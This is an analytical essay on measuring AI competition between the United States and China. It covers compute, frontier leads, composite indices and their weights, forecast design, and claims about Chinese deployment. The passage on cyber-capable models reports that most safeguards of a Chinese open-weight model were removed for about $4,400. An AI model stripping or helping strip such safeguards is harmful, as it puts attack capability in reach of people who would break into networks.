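Beckley's formula would make little sense for AI, for instance as a country's compute multiplied by its compute per person. Beckley uses income per person as a rough indicator of how much of a country's output must be spent on its own people. Chips don't have to support the population in that way, and a country with few people could put all of its compute into one military project.

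It is more useful to subtract the resources each country uses up and compare what is left. Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and needs 70 to serve its existing customers, while country B has 20 and needs 5. A has five times as much compute as B in total, but only twice as much left for training new models (30 units against 15). For a claim about productivity, the analyst would instead count the compute that serves customers and subtract the resources used on failed attempts and on checking the results.

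Beckley could check his formula against two centuries of contests with known winners. AI has no comparable record, so nobody could tell whether a general formula for "net AI power" was any good. A net figure for one stated purpose is easier to defend.

### When a short lead could be decisive

The timing example treats each month of progress as equally valuable. But some capabilities could change the contest as soon as one country has them. A six-month lead at the frontier might then matter far more than how quickly hospitals and factories adopt new models.

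Anthropic gives its own model, Mythos Preview, as an example. The model can find software weaknesses and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

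A small cyber unit can start using a new model without retraining a whole workforce. If both countries in the timing example needed only a month to field it, A would have the new capability to itself for six months, and B's faster rollout elsewhere would make no difference. Those six months matter most if A can use them to do something B can't undo. For example, A's spies might enter B's networks and leave themselves a way back in.

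Leakage can end such a lead quickly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Bot Mutiny adds that removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the United States should judge the danger from Chinese systems by what they can do, as well as by how far behind they are. The existence of a better American model does little to protect a bank whose network a Chinese model can break into.

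The other argument for the frontier is that AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead may grow. Suppose reaching a certain level of capability doubles the pace of research, and A gets there six months before B. In those six months A makes as much progress as it used to make in 12, so the gap in capability doubles. But B's pace then doubles too, so B still reaches each level of capability six months after A.

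B's lag grows only if A's research speeds up more than B's. If B is short of compute for experiments and its pace rises by only half, its lag grows from six months to nine after one year and 12 after two. Compute is therefore central to Anthropic's argument. The company cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten chip controls and stop distillation.

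ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the date is 2028 in the company's newer essay. A forecast that slips by a year or so is a weak reason to neglect everything that takes longer, though it could still be roughly right.

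METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the American lead is growing, because Chinese labs may be speeding up too. It would be better to track the lag in months over several years. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and a steady rise to well over a year would support Anthropic's view. A wider gap in test scores wouldn't be enough, because the gap could widen even with a constant lag if both countries were on the same accelerating path. Researchers could also run trials that give teams equal compute but let only some of them use the newest model.

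For military thresholds, the useful evidence would be how soon a unit began using a new model and whether the unit's gains lasted after the rival caught up. Governments will keep most of that secret, but records of software patches are easier to get. If most of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found were still unpatched when Zhipu released its model, American defenders gained little from their five-month lead.

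## Combining the variables in rankings and forecasts

Deciding which country leads in AI overall requires combining measures as different as compute, test scores and numbers of users. Composite indices do this by weighting several indicators and adding them up, so the result depends on the choice of indicators and weights, which most readers never see.

### How researchers build an index

Stanford University publishes one of the best-documented AI indices. In September 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues) ranked 36 countries using 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars. A revised paper with the same title, from November 2024, explains the method in detail.

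The researchers first chose indicators that had annual figures for many countries. They considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. None of the 42 indicators is an adoption rate, a test score or a measure of productivity.

The next step is to put dollars, patents and internet speeds on one scale. For each indicator, the lowest country gets 0, the highest gets 100, and the others fall in between:

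score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Stanford's figures for private AI investment in 2023 were $67.22 billion for the United States and $7.76 billion for China. If the lowest country had almost none, the United States would score 100 and China about 12. If American investment then doubled and nothing changed in China, China's score would fall to about 6. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the researchers use the median of the other countries.

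Finally, the team takes a weighted average of the scores. Four senior members each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the team used the medians. Research and development got 29% of the total weight, the economy 23%, infrastructure 17% and policy 11%. The other four pillars made up the rest.

An indicator's share of the final score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. The number of notable machine learning models a country produces counts for 3.7%, about the same as its internet speed. Having a national AI strategy counts for 4.4%. Publishing a strategy could therefore raise a country's score more than going from no notable models to the most in the world.

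Some indicators are totals and others are rates, so an index that combines them can give very different countries similar scores. On Stanford's sub-index of economic competitiveness for 2023, China came second with 27.09 points and Luxembourg third with 26.25. Luxembourg did well on rates from LinkedIn, such as the share of members with AI skills. The close scores are hardly evidence that its AI industry was nearly as strong as China's.

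The September and November papers also give different scores for the same year. China's score for 2023 rose from 36.41 to 40.17, and India overtook the United Arab Emirates for fourth place. In November the researchers gave less weight to pillars with patchy data, which probably explains much of the change, though they may also have updated some data.

### From second place to thirtieth

Haag compares four indices and finds that China's position varies far more than the United States' does. The table uses the scores and ranks from the October 2025 note.

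| Index | Countries | US rank | China's rank | China's score as a share of the US score | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Vibrancy | 36 | 1 | 2 | 57% | Inputs, research, numbers of models, AI laws |
| WIPO Global Innovation Index | 133 | 3 | 11 | 90% | Conditions for innovation of all kinds, and its results |
| Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness | 188 | 1 | 23 | 83% | Governments' readiness to use AI in public services |
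| IMF AI Preparedness | 174 | 3 | 30 | 83% | Conditions for adoption, such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation |

China ranks highest on the index where its score is lowest relative to the United States. On Stanford's index, it is a distant second with few countries close behind. On the IMF's, its score is much closer to that of the United States, but 26 other countries rank between them. Either index could therefore be used to argue that China is a close rival or that it is not, depending on whether its rank or its score is quoted.

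The indices also measure different things. Many of Stanford's indicators are national totals, which favour large countries. The IMF's index favours countries with good conditions for using AI, even if they develop little of it themselves. India ranks fourth on Stanford's index and 71st on the IMF's. None of the four indices measures what AI has achieved in a country, and the WIPO index covers innovation in general. Ding used an earlier edition of the WIPO index to find that China had a diffusion deficit.

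Haag dates the Stanford scores to 2025, but the November 2024 paper gives the same scores for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the new scores as 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China, which widens the American lead from 30 points to 42. But according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, Stanford had cut the number of scored indicators from 42 to 23, so the wider gap is weak evidence that China fell behind. The data also end before DeepSeek released R1. Stanford planned another update by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

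Oxford Insights changed what its index measures as well as the indicators it uses. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, earlier editions assessed how prepared a government was to deploy AI in public services, while the new one assesses how far it can use AI to benefit the public. A country's rank could change between editions because of this change alone.

The new edition has a pillar for public sector adoption, which brings it closer to measuring use. But a government can adopt AI without using it deeply. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* reports a survey of 60 economies, where government use of AI was often informal and limited to individual tasks.

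### How weights can reverse a ranking

The choice of weights can change which country ranks first. If country A scores 90 on capability and 50 on adoption, and country B scores 75 and 70, B leads by 72.5 to 70 when the two variables are weighted equally. A leads by 78 to 73.5 when capability has a weight of 70%.

| Weights (capability/adoption) | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
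| 70/30 | 78.0 | 73.5 | A |
| 40/60 | 66.0 | 72.0 | B |

Country A leads whenever capability gets more than about 57% of the weight. The right weight depends on what the ranking is for, so measuring the two countries can't determine it. Capability might deserve most of the weight in a comparison of cyber operations, and adoption might deserve more in a comparison of office productivity.

Rescaling the scores can reverse the ranking even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the adoption scores are percentages of firms, and the countries in the index range from 40% to 80%. Converting that range to a scale from 0 to 100 turns A's 50% into 25 and B's 70% into 75, which widens the gap from 20 points to 50. If the capability scores stay the same, the 70/30 weights now give A 70.5 and B 75.

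Adding the scores also lets a high score on one variable make up for a very low score on another. Under the 70/30 weights, a country with perfect models that nobody used would score 70 out of 100, although it would gain nothing from the models.

### What an index is good for

An index is still a better summary than one indicator chosen because it suits an argument. Its builders have to look at many kinds of evidence, and if they publish their method, readers can check the result. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes its default weights as the team's own assessment of what matters, and it lets users set their own weights.

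In the 2023 data, the United States came first on all three of Stanford's sub-indices, which cover innovation, economic competitiveness and policy, so it would lead under any weighting of the three. Its lead in what Stanford measures is therefore fairly secure. The order further down is much less so, since only about nine points separate third place from tenth.

A country's scores on the separate parts of an index can be more useful to a minister than its overall rank. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) reports that the Philippines scored 84.50 on policy capacity in the Oxford index but only 42.46 on development and diffusion.

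The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a national scorecard that would combine such indicators. It argues that current measurement focuses too much on benchmarks and too little on how AI performs in real use. It also recommends that policymakers separate early warnings, such as delays in connecting power plants to the grid, from later results, such as productivity gains. The same indicator can belong to either group, depending on the claim. Wider adoption, for example, is a late result of building data centres but an early sign of higher productivity.

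For claims about the United States and China, a scorecard needs at least one row for each variable.

| Variable | Indicator needed | Best current source | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compute that each country's developers can use, including chips they rent abroad | Epoch AI's estimates of compute by country | How busy the chips are, or who rents them |
| Capability | Scores on tests that developers have not seen | CAISI's evaluations, checked against Epoch AI's index | What unreleased models can do, or how well released ones do ordinary jobs |
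| Adoption | Answers to the same question from representative samples in both countries | Microsoft's AI User Share for people; nothing as broad for firms | Use of Doubao and other services that Microsoft leaves out |
| Depth of use | Share of an industry's routine work that relies on AI | Gallup's figures on daily use at work, for the United States only | Which tasks people use AI for, or anything about China |
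| Effectiveness | Change in results compared with similar firms or military units without AI | Randomised trials of particular kinds of work | Effects on whole economies, or differences between the two countries |
| Advantage | The same result in both countries, for one purpose | Costs and market shares in a named industry | Whether AI caused the difference |

The variables towards the bottom of the table matter most to claims about economic or military strength, but they have worse sources. This pushes people who build an index to base most of the total on inputs and research, because those have figures for every country.

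### Writing a forecast that can fail

"Will China lead the United States in AI by 2028?" is a poor forecast question because it doesn't define leading. A better question names the variable, the purpose, the rival, the date, the source and the threshold. For example:

*On 31 December 2027, will the best publicly available Chinese model trail the best publicly available American one by at least 12 months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index?*

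Here the variable is capability, and the purpose is general work with models that anyone can use. The question also needs a rule for measuring the lag, such as the gap between release dates. Twelve months is a useful threshold because it separates a forecast that the lag will stay near its 2023 to 2025 average of seven months from Anthropic's view that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A three-month threshold wouldn't separate them because the lag would exceed three months in both cases.

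The question should also say what happens if the source changes its method. Suppose someone had predicted in August 2025 that the Census Bureau's figure for American firms using AI would pass 15% by the end of the year. The figure did, but mostly because the Bureau changed its survey, so the forecaster would have won without being right about how fast firms were taking up AI. A rule that cancelled the question after such a change would have prevented this.

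A claim that runs from adoption to advantage needs several questions. Suppose an analyst says that wider use of AI will make Chinese car factories more competitive. The analyst could forecast each link separately:

1. At the end of 2028, will the share of car plants using AI to inspect parts be at least ten percentage points higher in China than in the United States?
2. Will Chinese plants that use it have cut their defect rates by at least 10% more than similar Chinese plants that don't?
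3. By the end of 2030, will China's cost advantage on comparable cars be at least five percentage points larger than in 2026?

Each forecast would also need a named source, and for the first two, somebody would have to run the survey. If the analyst is right about the first and wrong about the second, the mistake was in inferring results from use, which a single forecast about "leading in AI" would not have shown.

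### Why multiplying the probabilities goes wrong

Suppose the analyst gives the three questions probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying them gives a 12% chance that all three answers are yes. But that is correct only if the answer to one question tells us nothing about the others. The general rule is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, if the first is yes) × P(third, if the first two are yes)

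The links probably depend on one another. Good engineers make a plant more likely to adopt AI and to benefit from it, and a plant with fewer defects has lower costs. If the second probability rises to 70% when the first answer is yes, and the third rises to 60% when both earlier answers are yes, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%. That is twice the figure obtained by treating the links as independent.

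Dependence can also lower the combined probability. If Chinese plants adopt AI mainly to meet an official target, many may install it where it does little good. If the chance of better results after such a drive is 30%, and the third probability is still 40%, the chance of all three is about 7%.

The analyst put the probability that China's cost advantage will grow at 40%, which is separate from these figures because cheaper batteries could produce the same result without any help from AI. In the 25% case, the other 15 percentage points cover futures in which the advantage grows but at least one of the earlier answers is no, so the analyst's forecast for China's car industry would be correct but the explanation would be wrong.

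### Is China years ahead on deployment?

In January 2026 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, in which Klaassen and McDonald (2026) wrote, "On both deployment and public trust in AI, China may be years ahead." The essay belongs to a series meant to challenge conventional thinking, and "may" makes the claim tentative. But the sentence doesn't specify a purpose, source or threshold, and "deployment" could mean anything from buying robots to reorganising hospitals, so the claim has to be split up before anyone can check it.

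| Testable statement | Variable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China installs more industrial robots than the United States | Automation, with or without AI | Strong evidence for it |
| A larger share of Chinese organisations or workers use AI | Adoption | Some surveys support it, others don't |
| China's public reached today's American level of generative AI use years earlier | Adoption | Evidence against it |
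| Chinese firms rely on AI for more of their routine work | Depth of use | No comparable evidence |
| AI has raised output or improved services more in China | Effectiveness | No comparable evidence |
| Deployment has given China an edge in a named industry | Advantage | None offered |
| More people in China say they trust AI | Public attitudes | Survey evidence for it |

China installs far more robots than the United States, but it seems to have fewer per manufacturing worker. If China has 105 million manufacturing workers, as Klaassen and McDonald say, it had about 193 working robots for every 10,000 of them in 2024, compared with roughly 300 in the United States.

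The essay says that only 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have integrated AI into their work, but gives no Chinese figure for comparison. Haag lists better evidence for the essay's case. A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG put AI adoption at 89% in China and 53% in the United States, and a Japanese government survey put use of generative AI at 81.2% in China and 68.8% in the United States. However, Haag warns that private surveys often include too many large firms in industries that use AI heavily. A very large gap also looks doubtful because the McKinsey survey found a tie and the SAS survey found a smaller Chinese lead.

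China can't have been years ahead in the public's use of generative AI. It had about 249 million users at the end of 2024, or at most 25% of its working-age population. Even if all its users at the end of 2025 were of working age, China passed the American rate of 54.6% only during that year.

The essay's hospital examples are weaker than they sound. It describes Agent Hospital, a project at Tsinghua University, as a facility where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy. But *Agent Hospital* (2024), by Junkai Li and colleagues, who built the project, describes a simulation in which language models play the patients as well as the doctors. The 93% was a score on exam questions about respiratory diseases, so it measures capability. The essay adds that the project moved into Beijing's hospitals in 2025 and that DeepSeek had reached 260 hospitals across China. Those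 are examples of adoption, but 260 is less than 1% of China's more than 38,000 hospitals, and the essay gives no American figure for comparison.

It also says that AI has cut power outages from ten hours to three seconds. This would be evidence of effectiveness if the essay said where it happened and how similar grids without AI had performed. The figure is very unlikely to be a national average. Automatic switches, which can restore power without AI, might explain much of the improvement.

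Klaassen and McDonald cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72% of people in China and 32% in the United States said they trusted AI. Trust may make adoption easier, but it is a poor measure of adoption, since about half of American adults use chatbots despite the low level of trust. It is also unclear what being "years ahead" in trust would mean, because American trust may never follow the same path as China's.

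The essay's advice doesn't depend on China being years ahead. The United States could gain from wider use of AI and better safety testing even if it already led on deployment. But the claim about China could be tested with a question such as this:

*In a survey of representative samples of factories with at least 100 employees, carried out in both countries during 2028, will the share that rely on AI for daily quality inspection be at least 15 percentage points higher in China than in the United States?*

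A yes would support one part of the claim, that China leads in the routine use of AI in factories. To find out whether China was years ahead, the researchers would have to repeat the survey until American factories reached China's 2028 level. If American factories reached that level by 2029, China's lead would have been about a year.
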